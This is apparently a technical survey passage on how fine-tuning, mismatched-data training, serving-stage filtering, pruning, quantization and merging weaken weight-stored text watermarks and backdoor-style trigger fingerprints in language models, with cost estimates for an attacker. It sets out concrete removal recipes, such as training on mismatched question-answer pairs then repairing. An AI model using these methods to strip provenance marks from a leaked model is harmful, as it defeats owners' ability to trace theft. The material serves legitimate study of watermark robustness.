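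The method relies on the network having memorised the triggers. It searches for artificial images that the network strongly associates with each class, some of which resemble the secret triggers. It then fine-tunes the network to stop giving these lookalikes the preset labels, using other reconstructed images to help preserve accuracy on ordinary images. The attacker doesn't need to know which kind of trigger the owner used.

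The search for artificial images takes compute, so a removal that uses less than 2% of the data may still take more than 2% of the training compute. Lu and colleagues also allow a larger loss of performance than Lukas's team did. They report that the networks kept at least 90% of their performance after removal, which could mean a drop to about 85% for a classifier that starts at 94% accuracy. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that removal must use a fixed share of the original training set, the assumption that kept the ratio flat.

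### From classifiers to language models

That assumption fits language models badly. Developers train a classifier on a small set of images dozens of times over, and an attacker could conceivably have a third of those images. If training Llama 2 7B used each of its two trillion tokens about once, ten epochs over a third of them would process 6.7 trillion tokens and take more than three times the compute of the original training. An attacker would instead choose a dataset of a convenient size, which need not grow when the developer trains on more text.

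Repair may also differ for language models. In the classifier experiments, accuracy fell mainly when the attacker had too few images of the right kind, and in *REFIT* it fell further on tasks with more classes. General text is much easier to obtain than labelled photographs, so a language model should be easier to repair, though it is harder to check that the repair is complete.

The marks also differ. A classifier's trigger mark typically consists of about a hundred unusual pictures that never come up in ordinary use. A secret prompt in a language model is much like this, so the early results on learning rates are a reasonable warning for owners who rely on one. But any fine-tuning on ordinary text works directly against a text watermark in the weights, and none of the classifier experiments tested that kind of mark.

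## Fine-tuning away text watermarks stored in language model weights

Text watermarks stored in a model's weights all make the model slightly prefer certain words. The schemes differ in how they put this preference into the weights and how the owner checks for it in a passage.

### How the marks get in and how owners find them

Gu and colleagues put a green-list watermark into a model's weights by distillation, training a copy of the model to imitate the original running with watermarking software. In the tests below, the software adds 2 to the score of every green token, which multiplies the odds of a given green token against a given red one by about 7.4. The owner tests for the watermark by counting the green tokens in a passage.

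GaussMark, which Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari introduced in 2025, needs no training. The owner adds random noise, *ξ*, to one matrix of weights and keeps both the noise and the original model. To test a passage, the owner computes a gradient, *g*, which is the direction in which to adjust those weights to make the original model more likely to write that passage. The score is

score = (*ξ* · *g*) / (*σ* ‖*g*‖)

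where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and ‖*g*‖ is the length of the gradient. As Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) explain in *MarkTune*, a passage that has nothing to do with the noise gets a score from the standard normal distribution, so it passes 1.64 about one time in twenty. For a passage from the marked model, the gradient tends to point partly along the noise, which raises the score.

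Christ and colleagues put their random offsets in the output layer, one for each token in the vocabulary. Each offset raises or lowers its token's score by the same amount in every context. The test adds up the offsets of the distinct tokens in a passage. The total is close to zero on average for ordinary text and positive for marked text. An owner who gets hold of the suspect's weights can also check the offsets directly, without any text.

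OpenStamp, the scheme by Bakshi and colleagues, changes the output layer in a way that depends on context. The model sums up the passage so far as a list of numbers, *h*, and the output layer turns *h* into a score for each token. OpenStamp adds a matrix Δ*W* to that layer, built from three others:

Δ*W* = *GSP*

*P* rearranges *h* so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. *S* turns the result into a mixture of 254 green lists, and *G* raises the scores of the tokens on those lists. Because the change acts only through these 254 lists, it is low-rank, meaning that it has few independent directions for a matrix of its size. The test takes the ratio of each token's probability under the marked model to its probability under the original, and averages the logarithm of this ratio over the passage.

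The owner has to keep the original output layer secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other. OpenStamp therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public. Llama 2's unmarked weights are public, so the experiments on it only simulate a real release.

### Detection after eight million tokens

Gloaguen and colleagues put the first three of these marks into Llama 2 7B and fine-tuned it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked on Reddit. Each step processed 32 passages of 512 tokens. They then had the model continue 100 news articles for 200 tokens each, and measured how often the mark was detected when 5% of unmarked text was falsely flagged. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when another model (here Llama 3 8B) predicts the text better. Other runs used OpenMathInstruct, a set of maths problems with solutions. The table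 gives detection rates, with perplexity in brackets.

| Training after marking | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Offsets in the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 (6.6) | 0.99 (7.5) | 0.98 (7.5) |
| Web text, 500 steps | 0.35 (5.7) | 0.48 (7.7) | 0.24 (7.1) |
| Web text, 2,500 steps | 0.22 (5.5) | 0.29 (7.1) | 0.23 (7.0) |
| Maths, 500 steps | 0.75 (4.9) | 0.69 (6.4) | 0.67 (6.4) |
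| Maths, 2,500 steps | 0.55 (4.6) | 0.66 (5.8) | 0.51 (5.9) |
| Maths with LoRA, 500 steps | 0.99 (6.4) | 0.97 (7.2) | 0.98 (6.9) |
| Maths with LoRA, 2,500 steps | 0.99 (6.5) | 0.96 (7.2) | 0.95 (7.0) |

A second distilled watermark, which makes the model's choices follow a secret sequence of random numbers, started with a detection rate of 0.81 and fell to 0.09 after 500 steps on web text, barely above the 0.05 expected from false alarms alone. Each rate comes from only 100 samples and could be off by up to about ten percentage points, so the differences between marks after 2,500 steps could be due to chance, but the drop from 0.99 is far too large for that.

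The 500 steps processed 500 × 32 × 512 tokens, or about 8.2 million. That is about 4 millionths of the 2 trillion tokens that Meta used to train the model. For 2,500 steps, the fraction is about 2 in 100,000. At the H800 speed and price assumed earlier, the 500 steps would take about 23 minutes on one GPU and cost 77 cents. Gu and colleagues used about 20 times as many tokens as the 500 steps did to add a watermark of this kind.

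An attacker could probably remove the mark with less compute. Gloaguen and colleagues studied how fine-tuning by ordinary users affects a mark, and didn't look for the method of removal that takes the least compute. They raised the learning rate gradually to a maximum of 0.00001 over the first 500 steps, so it averaged about half that during those steps. In the image classifier experiments, a higher learning rate could remove a mark that otherwise survived fine-tuning. An attacker using this kind of training also wouldn't need to know the key, or even that the mark exists.

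Fine-tuning did little harm to text quality as measured by perplexity, the only measure Gloaguen's team used. After 500 steps on web text, perplexity fell from 6.6 to 5.7 for the green-list model and rose from 7.5 to 7.7 for GaussMark. Lower perplexity doesn't always mean better text, since repetitive text is easy to predict, but training on a few million tokens of ordinary text at a low learning rate is unlikely to do much damage.

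LoRA worked more slowly on web text. The green-list watermark's detection rate was still 0.76 after 500 steps and 0.52 after 2,500. Each LoRA step takes less compute than a step of full fine-tuning, but the 2,500 steps still used about 0.0014% of the training compute. That is over three times as much as 500 steps of full fine-tuning used, and it removed less of the watermark.

For the offsets in the output layer, LoRA lowered the rate to 0.94 and then to 0.62. Gloaguen's team applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which left the offsets unchanged, so the earlier layers must have changed in ways that partly cancelled the offsets.

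The team also tried to make the green-list mark last longer. They identified the weights through which fine-tuning seemed to remove the mark, then embedded the mark again without using them. After 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate was 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version.

### Training on a single subject

Fine-tuning on maths removed much less of the watermarks, and with LoRA it removed almost nothing. Each maths passage had at most 2,048 tokens, so 500 steps covered at most 33 million tokens, and probably far fewer because most problems are short.

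However, the detection rates in the table all come from news articles. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested their maths-trained models on answers to maths questions, none of the watermarks survived. Their explanation is that fine-tuning moves a model towards the patterns of the fine-tuning text, which has no watermark. The watermark therefore fades fastest in output that resembles that text.

Bakshi and colleagues saw the same pattern after fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with LoRA for one pass over Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with answers. Using a detection threshold that falsely flagged 1% of unmarked text, they detected OpenStamp in all of the model's news samples but in 70% of its answers to instructions. They detected the distilled green-list watermark in 95% of the news samples and 9% of the answers.

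Fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap. Watermarks are weaker where a model has little choice of words. On Python code, the detection rate for the distilled watermark was only 13% before any fine-tuning, though that test used a stricter limit on false alarms.

An attacker who wants a model for a single job only needs to remove the watermark from the text the model produces for that job. An owner who suspects that a specialised model is based on theirs should therefore also test it on other subjects.

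### Why fine-tuning weakens the evidence

Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, measured how fine-tuning affects the OpenStamp watermark and derived a formula for its loss. They watermarked Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, then trained each with LoRA on OpenWebText for 500 steps. Each step used 16 passages of 256 tokens, for a total of about 2 million tokens. For Llama 2, this fine-tuning took about 0.7 millionths of the compute used to train the model.

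The detection rate fell from 94.8% to 28.8% on Llama and from 85.4% to 11.6% on Mistral. Both models also became slightly better at predicting a set of reference passages. Shekhar's team had kept the marked output layer frozen, so all of Δ*W* remained in the weights. An owner with access to those weights could have found it, even though detection now failed on most of the text samples.

Their formula describes what happens at one point in a passage, where the marked model gives each token *v* a probability *q*(*v*). Let *d*(*v*) be the amount that the mark added to the token's score, and *r*(*v*) the amount that fine-tuning then added. If the model picks *v*, the owner's evidence goes up by *d*(*v*) minus a constant that is the same for every token. Fine-tuning multiplies each probability by e<sup>*r*(*v*)</sup> and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When *r* is small, the new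 probability is about

*q*(*v*) × [1 + *r*(*v*) − *r̄*]

where *r̄* is the average of *r*, weighted by the probabilities *q*. The expected evidence therefore changes by about

Σ<sub>v</sub> *q*(*v*) *d*(*v*) [*r*(*v*) − *r̄*] = Cov<sub>q</sub>(*d*, *r*)

Fine-tuning changes the expected evidence for the watermark by approximately the covariance between the mark's changes to the token scores and fine-tuning's changes to them. This covariance is negative when fine-tuning tends to lower the scores of tokens that the mark raised. Suppose the marked model has two equally likely choices, and the mark added 1 to the score of one and nothing to the other. If fine-tuning lowers the first score by 0.2 and leaves the second alone, the covariance is −0.05, and the exact change in expected evidence is −0.0498.

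The approximation was also close in the real models. On Llama, LoRA reduced the evidence by an average of 0.211 per token, against a predicted 0.216. On Mistral, the figures were 0.167 and 0.182. Over a 64-token sample, the reduction on Llama adds up to about 13.5, while the owner needs a total of 4.6 to declare a match.

The covariance is negative because the owner's green tokens are not over-represented in web text. A model that gives them extra probability predicts such text a little worse than it could, and training corrects the error. If training restored the original probabilities completely, *r* would equal −*d* plus a constant, and all the evidence would be gone.

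Whether a change to the model removes the watermark depends more on the change's direction than on its size. Shekhar and colleagues measured size as the gap between the largest and smallest changes that a modification makes to any token's score. On Llama, the average gap was 10.4 for LoRA and 7.9 for pruning 30% of the weights, yet pruning left the detection rate at 90.8%. A change directed exactly against the watermark could halve the expected evidence with a gap of only about 0.4. Much smaller changes than fine-tuning on general text could therefore remove the watermark, but an attacker without the key doesn't know which direction they should take.

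The formula can explain the loss only after fine-tuning, because computing it requires the original, marked and fine-tuned models. It doesn't predict how many steps will remove a mark. Shekhar's team also derived an upper limit on how often the test could miss marked text, but the limit was 100% in every case they tried, so it gives the owner no guarantee of detection.

### Marks that seem to last longer

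Bakshi and colleagues are more optimistic about OpenStamp. They trained watermarked models on OpenWebText with LoRA for up to 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens. They report that all four watermarks faded, but OpenStamp stayed easier to detect than the other three. This seems hard to reconcile with the 28.8% that Shekhar's team found after 2 million tokens.

The difference probably comes mostly from the tests. Bakshi's team used 200-token samples and set the threshold so that 1% of human-written samples would be flagged. Shekhar's team used 64-token samples, which carry less evidence, and a threshold that guarantees at most 1% false alarms. That threshold produced no false alarms in 500 samples per model, so it may have been stricter than necessary. Their fine-tuned Llama still had plenty of the watermark left. A random sample from it scored higher than a random unmarked sample 97.5%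 of the time, compared with 93% for Mistral.

Bakshi's team also tried a more drastic attack, replacing the watermarked output layer with random numbers and retraining only that layer. After 800 million tokens, perplexity was still 352, against 15 for the watermarked model, so the attack had ruined the model. This crude method takes a lot of compute, but an attacker has no reason to choose it when ordinary fine-tuning takes much less.

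*MarkTune* strengthens GaussMark by starting with weak noise and then using reinforcement learning to reward the model for text with a high GaussMark score and penalise it for moving away from good text. On news samples from Llama 2 7B, this raised the detection rate at 1% false alarms from 71% to 98%. Zhao and colleagues report that the mark kept substantial detection power after 1,500 LoRA steps on web text, which they credit to the strong initial signal. They followed the set-up of Gloaguen's team, and if they also used its batch size, 1,500 steps would be about 25 million tokens, or 8 millionths of the training compute.

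These fine-tuning runs on web text each used at most about 60 million tokens, about 0.003% of the number used to train Llama 2 7B, so a watermark that survives them has survived only a little further training.

### Combining evidence from many samples

At a detection rate of 0.35, the test misses most single passages, but the owner may be able to test many passages from the same model. If the owner collects 100 samples of 200 tokens each, or about 15,000 words, the test should flag about 35 of them if they come from the green-list model after 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, compared with about 5 if they come from a model without the watermark.

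If the samples are independent, an unwatermarked model has less than a one in a million chance of passing 19 times or more, while the fine-tuned model would do so more than 99.9% of the time. After 2,500 steps, the detection rate is 0.22, and the owner would need about 200 samples to be similarly confident. The owner should need fewer samples if they add up the scores instead of counting passes.

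The weak point is the assumption that the samples' scores are independent. The offsets of Christ and colleagues favour the same tokens everywhere, so if those tokens are common in one kind of writing, unmarked samples of that writing will all score a little too high. Combining more samples then makes a false accusation look stronger. OpenStamp has a similar problem, as Bakshi and colleagues note that the typical score of unmarked text depends on its source. An owner who combines samples should therefore compare the total score with the scores of many unmarked models answering the same prompts.

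How well fine-tuning hides a watermark therefore depends on what the owner wants to find out. After 8.2 million tokens of training, the owner has mostly lost the ability to tell whether a marked model wrote one short article. But an owner who wants to know whether a rival's online service runs on a leaked model can keep sending prompts until there is enough text to detect the watermark, so the same training may not hide it at all.

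None of these experiments continued until a test on combined samples could no longer detect the mark, so how much training it takes to remove a mark completely is still unknown. In the green-list runs on web text, the detection rate was 30 percentage points above the false-alarm rate after 500 steps and 17 points above it after 2,500, so five times as much training removed less than half of the remaining gap. Part of the slowdown comes from Gloaguen's team lowering the learning rate during the run, but the last traces of a mark may well take much more training to remove than the first.

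## Fine-tuning away secret trigger responses in language models

A trigger mark is better protected from fine-tuning than a text watermark is. Ordinary text almost never contains the secret prompts, so fine-tuning on it doesn't correct the preset answers, and the model loses them only as a side effect of learning something else. How soon that happens depends on the prompts and answers the owner chose and how the owner trained the model on them.

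### Three designs

*Instructional Fingerprinting* trains a model to answer ten prompts, each a jumble of characters, with the Japanese word for hedgehog. A later version of the method wraps each jumble in a dialogue in which a user asks the assistant to decrypt a message, and trains the model only on the answer, not on the jumble as well. *Instructional Fingerprinting* reports that with the bare prompts, fine-tuning cut the trigger success rate to between 32% and 44% on ten of eleven models. With both changes, the rate stayed at 100% in eleven of twelve tests and fell to 75% in the other.

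*UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds its mark from under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries that hardly ever appeared in the model's training text. The model has few associations with these tokens, so it can learn a new one without changing much else, and later fine-tuning data rarely include them. The mark is a single prompt of 11 to 15 such tokens, which the model answers with five more. Planting it in Llama 2 7B Chat took six minutes, compared with 25 for Instructional Fingerprinting. However, the marked model also gave the preset answer to 5.6% of random token strings of similar length, so someone who suspects this kind of mark might find it by guessing.

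Chain & Hash can use natural questions. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) start with ten questions and a list of 256 short answers such as "Sure". For each question, they feed the question and both complete lists into a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a number that nobody can control. The last byte of that number determines the answer. An owner therefore can't make up questions to fit the replies of someone else's model.

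The owner can claim the model if it gives at least two of the ten answers, so an attacker has to remove at least nine. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unmarked model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving any given answer, which means it has a 1 in 22,000 chance of giving two or more.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

In *MEraser*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned marked copies of Llama 2 7B on about 6,000 ordinary conversations. This erased Chain & Hash completely and cut UTF's trigger success rate to 3%, but Instructional Fingerprinting's stayed at 100%. If the conversations averaged 1,000 tokens and the model went through them once, the fine-tuning used 6 million tokens, or 3 millionths of the number used to train the model. They suggest that Chain & Hash is fragile because it gives each question its own answer, and new training easily overwrites such a narrow link, while Instructional Fingerprinting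 ties many prompts to one answer.

But the marks also differed in how they were planted. For Instructional Fingerprinting, Zhang's team downloaded a model that the method's creators had marked by full fine-tuning. The team planted the other two marks itself, using LoRA. Two other teams tested the same designs but planted them differently. Yue, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PREE*, planted Instructional Fingerprinting with LoRA, while Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, used full fine-tuning for every mark.

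| Mark | Planted by | Later fine-tuning | Trigger success afterwards | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Full fine-tuning | 15,000 to 52,000 samples, three times over | 75–100% | *Instructional Fingerprinting* |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Full fine-tuning | 52,000 samples | 100% | Fu and colleagues |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Full fine-tuning | 6,000 conversations | 100% | Zhang and colleagues |
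| Instructional Fingerprinting | LoRA | 1,000 to 52,000 samples | 0% | Yue and colleagues |
| UTF | Full fine-tuning | Up to 200,000 samples | 100% | Cai and colleagues |
| UTF | LoRA | 6,000 conversations | 3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Chain & Hash | Full fine-tuning | 52,000 samples | 100% | Fu and colleagues |
| Chain & Hash | LoRA | 6,000 conversations | 0% | Zhang and colleagues |

In these tests, the marks planted by full fine-tuning lasted, and those planted with LoRA mostly or entirely disappeared, whatever their design. Instructional Fingerprinting had already reported that marks planted with LoRA were easier to erase, and Yue and colleagues partly attribute their own 0% result to this. Zhang's team also planted Chain & Hash with only ten samples, whereas Russinovich and colleagues add copies of each question padded with random tokens, which they say makes the mark much more robust.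 They report that heavy fine-tuning weakens the mark but doesn't remove it in most cases. The quick loss of Chain & Hash in Zhang's test may therefore be due more to how it was planted than to the hashed answers.

Whether fine-tuning removes a mark also depends on the base model. Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, fine-tuned four marked models on datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 samples. Chain & Hash disappeared from all four. Instructional Fingerprinting disappeared from Llama 2 and Llama 3, but on Mistral it kept a success rate of 75% to 100%.

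Their own mark shows that a mark planted with LoRA can survive fine-tuning. The model memorises 100 ordinary news articles, and the owner checks whether a suspect model assigns them unusually high probability. After Llama 2 was fine-tuned, the test still recognised 76% to 98% of the articles, depending on which articles the model had memorised and what it was fine-tuned on. It also wrongly flagged 5% of other articles. The test needs the suspect model's token probabilities, which a service may not reveal.

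### Marks built to survive fine-tuning

Training a model to give an answer it assigns very low probability requires a large change to the model. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses answers that are already plausible under the model. The method, called Perinucleus sampling after the region just outside a cell's nucleus, starts with an ordinary English prompt and ranks the possible next tokens by probability. It excludes the top tokens that together account for 80% of the probability, then picks the answer at random from the next three. The resulting answers are sensible but unusual, with an average probability of 1.4% in the unmarked model.

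Researchers planted up to 24,576 secret trigger responses, or marks, in Llama 3.1 8B with little loss on standard benchmarks, then fine-tuned the model on the Alpaca instructions. Of 1,024 Perinucleus marks, 77% survived, compared with 8.9% of marks that paired English prompts with random answers. Of 8,192 Perinucleus marks, over 60% survived, or about 4,900. The planting method includes steps that keep the model close to its original state. Without those steps, 97% of the 1,024 marks survived, but the average benchmark score was 58.0 instead of 61.1.

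With this many marks, a lower success rate doesn't mean that the owner has lost the evidence. The owner picked each answer at random from three, so another model can match at most a third of them on average. For *M* marks, *m* matches and *k* candidate answers per mark, Nasery and colleagues give this limit:

false-alarm rate ≤ exp[−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²]

With 1,024 marks, requiring 426 matches (42%) keeps the false-alarm rate below one in a million. With 8,192 marks, requiring 36% is enough. Both models were well above these thresholds after fine-tuning. Even the random answers, of which 8.9% survived, would give the owner about 91 matches, whereas an unmarked model should produce almost none.

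Yue and colleagues plant false facts by editing a model's weights directly. They put an invented scholarly source in front of each of 100 questions about places, and the edited model answers "Virendale", a place that doesn't exist. They calculate the edit to produce these answers while disturbing the model's existing knowledge as little as possible.

Before fine-tuning, 92% of the prompts worked on Llama 3 8B and 98% on Qwen2.5 7B. After LoRA fine-tuning on up to 52,000 samples, 51–64% still worked on Llama and 97–98% on Qwen. More data didn't steadily lower the rate on Llama, which was 64% after 1,000 samples, 51% after 6,000 and 57% after 52,000. When Yue's team planted 500 facts instead of 100, about 90% survived on Llama. More fine-tuning of the same kind may therefore never remove this mark, and the tokens used in these tests are a lower limit on how many it would take.

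### Removal with mismatched data

Someone who wants to remove a mark can also train the model on mismatched data. Zhang and colleagues first trained marked models on 300 samples whose questions and answers didn't belong together. This disturbs the links between prompts and answers in general, including the secret ones. They then repaired the models with 600 normal samples, and neither stage used the secret prompts.

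The trigger success rate fell from 100% to 0% for all three marks on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and AmberChat 7B, and stayed at 0% after the repair. The table gives the perplexity of each marked model before removal and after repair.

| Mark | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | AmberChat 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 4.80 → 7.31 | 4.09 → 6.87 | 4.26 → 9.10 |
| UTF | 9.31 → 4.48 | 5.01 → 4.12 | 7.62 → 5.01 |
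| Chain & Hash | 6.71 → 4.65 | 5.11 → 4.00 | 9.10 → 4.91 |

Zhang's team trained on the mismatched samples 5 to 50 times and the normal ones 5 to 10 times, depending on the mark and the damage, for a total of 4,500 to 21,000 samples counting repeats. If a sample averages 500 tokens, *R* is about 2.3 million to 10.5 million tokens. They used LoRA, so the cost ratio is 2*R*/(3*D*). For Llama 2 7B, that is 0.8 to 3.5 millionths. On one H800, with the same assumptions as before, the work would take 4 to 20 minutes and cost 14 to 66 cents. Samples of 2,000 tokens would raise the upper estimate to 14 millionths, thousands of times below the 10% of training cost that Zhang and colleagues allowed their attacker.

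Fu and colleagues repeated the attack on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using marks they had planted by full fine-tuning. The attack removed 90–100% of the trigger responses, whereas fine-tuning on 52,000 ordinary samples had removed none. The kind of data evidently matters far more than the amount. If a mark survives ordinary fine-tuning, customers are unlikely to erase it by accident, but the owner still knows very little about the cost of erasing it on purpose. Neither team tried the attack on Perinucleus marks or on the edited facts of Yue and colleagues, so those may cost more to remove.

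Zhang's team also trained a LoRA correction once, on an unmarked base model, and added it to marked copies. This removed most of the marks, although one UTF model kept a success rate of 37.5%. Later attackers who reused the correction would need no training tokens. But making it requires an unmarked copy of the base model, which is easy to get for a public model like Llama 2 and much harder for a private model that has leaked.

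### Damage to the model and doubt about success

The repair was incomplete for Instructional Fingerprinting, with perplexity ending 52% to 114% higher than before removal. Another comparison by Zhang's team found a rise only from 4.62 to 4.72, so the damage may vary a lot between runs. Removing the other two marks appeared to improve the models, but Zhang and colleagues think that planting the marks had made the models overfit. The unmarked model would therefore be a better baseline.

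Benchmark scores also fell. The Mistral model with the UTF mark dropped from 48.1% to 40.3% on the first part of ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. Guessing among the three possible answers gets about 33%, so the model lost roughly half of its advantage over guessing. It kept 84% of its original score, short of the 90% that Zhang's team required. On four other benchmarks it kept between 89% and 96%.

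Repairing the model more fully would probably still take little compute. Using 1,000 normal samples instead of 600 improved three of four benchmark scores. Full fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of good text would use only 0.005% of Llama 2 7B's training compute. But nobody has shown that this would restore everything the model lost, and an attacker may not have suitable data for skills that the owner taught with private examples.

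The attacker also can't check the result without knowing the triggers. Fu and colleagues point out that the method needs different settings for each mark, which are hard to choose blind. Mild settings may leave the mark in place, while harsh ones do more damage than necessary. A hundred runs, at the higher estimate of 3.5 millionths of the training compute each, would use only 0.035% of it, but the attacker couldn't tell which of the hundred models was clean. Two surviving Chain & Hash answers are enough for the owner to make a claim. That risk might deter a company with a lot to lose in court, but probably not an anonymous user.

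### Defeating the test without training

An operator who offers a stolen model only as an online service may not need to change its weights, because the operator controls the model's inputs and outputs and the owner sees only the replies. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten published schemes that identify a model from its replies, including Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and Perinucleus marks. Without retraining the models, they evaded every check for eight of the schemes and most checks for the other two, while keeping the models highly useful. Fu and colleagues used different methods at the serving stage and blocked on average between 78% and 100% of the trigger responses, depending on the mark and the method.

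An operator who suppresses the trigger responses without fine-tuning uses no removal tokens, so the cost ratio is zero. Doing so instead requires extra computing for each reply or makes the answers somewhat worse. The ratio calculated from training therefore overstates how well a trigger mark protects the model when the owner can only send prompts to a service.

The mark is still in the weights, however. If the thief publishes them, or a court orders the operator to hand them over, the owner can run the secret prompts without interference. Only an attacker who expects that to happen needs to remove the mark.

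## Pruning, quantization and merging

Fine-tuning requires data and some training, while quantization, pruning and merging require little or none of either. In tests on language models, most watermarks survived quantization and simple pruning. Merging removed many watermarks, but diluting a watermark this way requires an unwatermarked model closely related to the watermarked one.

### Why compression preserves marks

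The simplest quantization tools use a fixed rule to round each weight to one of 256 values at 8 bits, or one of 16 at 4 bits. Others run sample text through the model and choose the rounded values that change its internal outputs least. Many pruning tools similarly remove weights that have little effect on the outputs. A watermarked model's outputs include its preference for certain words, so a tool that closely preserves those outputs also preserves the watermark.

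Gloaguen and colleagues compressed their watermarked copies of Llama 2 7B with several tools of each kind. The table gives the range of detection rates across tools when 5% of unwatermarked text is falsely flagged.

| Mark | Before | 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 20% of weights pruned | 50% of weights pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
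| Distilled secret sequence | 0.81 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.76–0.89 |
| GaussMark | 0.99 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91–0.97 |
| Offsets in the output layer | 0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | Not tested | Not tested |

An attacker has little room to compress the model further, because quantizing it below 4 bits or pruning more than half its weights made its text too poor to be useful.

*PRO* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ran similar tests on Llama 3 8B with 5,000 samples per model instead of 100, which makes small losses easier to see. The green-list mark's detection rate started at 0.956 and stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 under every tool. The secret-sequence mark's rate started lower, at 0.779, and one 4-bit method cut it to 0.535.

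OpenStamp also survived compression. After 8-bit quantization or 30% pruning, Shekhar and colleagues detected the watermark in 85.6% to 94.8% of samples. The detection rate dropped noticeably only for the pruned Llama model, from 94.8% to 90.8%.

Their pruning removed the smallest weights in each layer without checking the outputs, and it raised Llama's perplexity by 18.5%, so the mark must have survived for some other reason. Pruning errors are probably almost unrelated to the secret green lists, so they raise the scores of green tokens about as often as they lower them. In the covariance formula from the same study, such errors nearly cancel out. Neither form of compression reduced the evidence by more than about 0.01 per token on average, roughly a twentieth of the loss from LoRA fine-tuning on Llama.

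### Removing whole parts of the network

Structured pruning removes entire rows, columns or layers, which makes the model faster on ordinary hardware but is a rougher change. Zhang and colleagues tested it on trigger marks in Llama 2 7B, as a comparison for their own removal method. Two of their four variants removed 5% of the model, choosing the parts with the smallest weights, measured in slightly different ways. The other two removed 20%, one at random and the other by estimating which parts mattered least. The table gives trigger success rates, with perplexity in brackets.

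| Mark | Before | Smallest weights, first measure (5%) | Smallest weights, second measure (5%) | Random (20%) | Least important (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% (4.8) | 87.5% (8.4) | 100% (7.7) | 50% (5.8) | 100% (5.6) |
| UTF | 100% (9.3) | 3% (12.4) | 81% (11.5) | 0% (9.0) | 3% (8.6) |
| Chain & Hash | 100% (6.7) | 30% (12.7) | 40% (12.3) | 30% (9.1) | 70% (8.2) |

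These results are erratic, since two nearly identical ways of choosing which small weights to prune left UTF at 3% and 81%. Chain & Hash kept at least three of its ten preset answers under all four variants, so it survived by its owner's standard, which requires two.

Perplexity got worse in ten of the twelve runs. The two exceptions are UTF models, whose perplexity was already high after planting. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the same model's perplexity to 4.3, about half its value after pruning.

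Gloaguen's team did not test structured pruning because developers normally fine-tune a model afterwards to restore its performance. The fine-tuning would probably contribute more than the pruning to removing a text watermark. Pruning and fine-tuning together might remove a trigger mark better than either would alone, but this is a guess, because Zhang's team reports no retraining after pruning.

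### Averaging with an unmarked relative

The simplest kind of merging takes a weighted average of two models, weight by weight. Let *B* be the weights of an unmarked base model and *m* the change that the mark made to them, so that the marked model is *B* + *m*. If the marked model gets a share *α* of the total, the merged model is

*α*(*B* + *m*) + (1 − *α*)*B* = *B* + *αm*

The mark shrinks to a fraction *α* of its original size, and what the two models share doesn't change. Gloaguen et al. used a variant called SLERP, which moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. For two models this similar, both paths usually give nearly the same result.

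| Share of unmarked base | Distilled green list | Distilled secret sequence | GaussMark | Offsets in the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The offsets lasted longest partly because merging with SLERP in equal shares shrinks them to 71% of their size rather than 50%. This happens because the base model has no offsets to average with.

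On Llama 3 8B, Xue and colleagues found a steeper fall for the green-list watermark, from 0.956 to 0.304 when the models were merged in equal shares. Perplexity improved from 4.9 to 3.8, which makes sense if merging undoes some of the harm the watermark did to the text.

If the marked model differs from the base only by the mark, an attacker who has the base gains nothing by merging, because the base is already unmarked and just as good. Merging is useful to an attacker only when the marked model contains something else of value, such as a company's private fine-tuning of a public model. If that fine-tuning changed the weights by *s*, the merged model is *B* + *α*(*s* + *m*), so the merge dilutes the fine-tuned skill along with the mark.

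Merging can erase the skill a model gained from specialist training. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026), a maths specialist based on Llama 3.1 8B solved 47.1% of a set of maths problems, up from 42.0% before the specialist training. Merging it in equal parts with a German specialist brought the score back down to 42.0%.

### Who has a relative to merge with

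Averaging works only if both models descend from the same trained base. Two networks trained separately use different neurons for the same job, so averaging them would mix unrelated weights. This requirement doesn't prevent people from merging public models. Scharff's team counts over 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, and merging can unintentionally weaken a watermark.

However, if the owner marks a model before releasing it and never publishes the unmarked version, users can merge only descendants of the marked model. Gloaguen and colleagues consider this the normal case. Someone who steals an unreleased model may have no related model to merge it with, unless the owner built it on a public base or an earlier version also became available.

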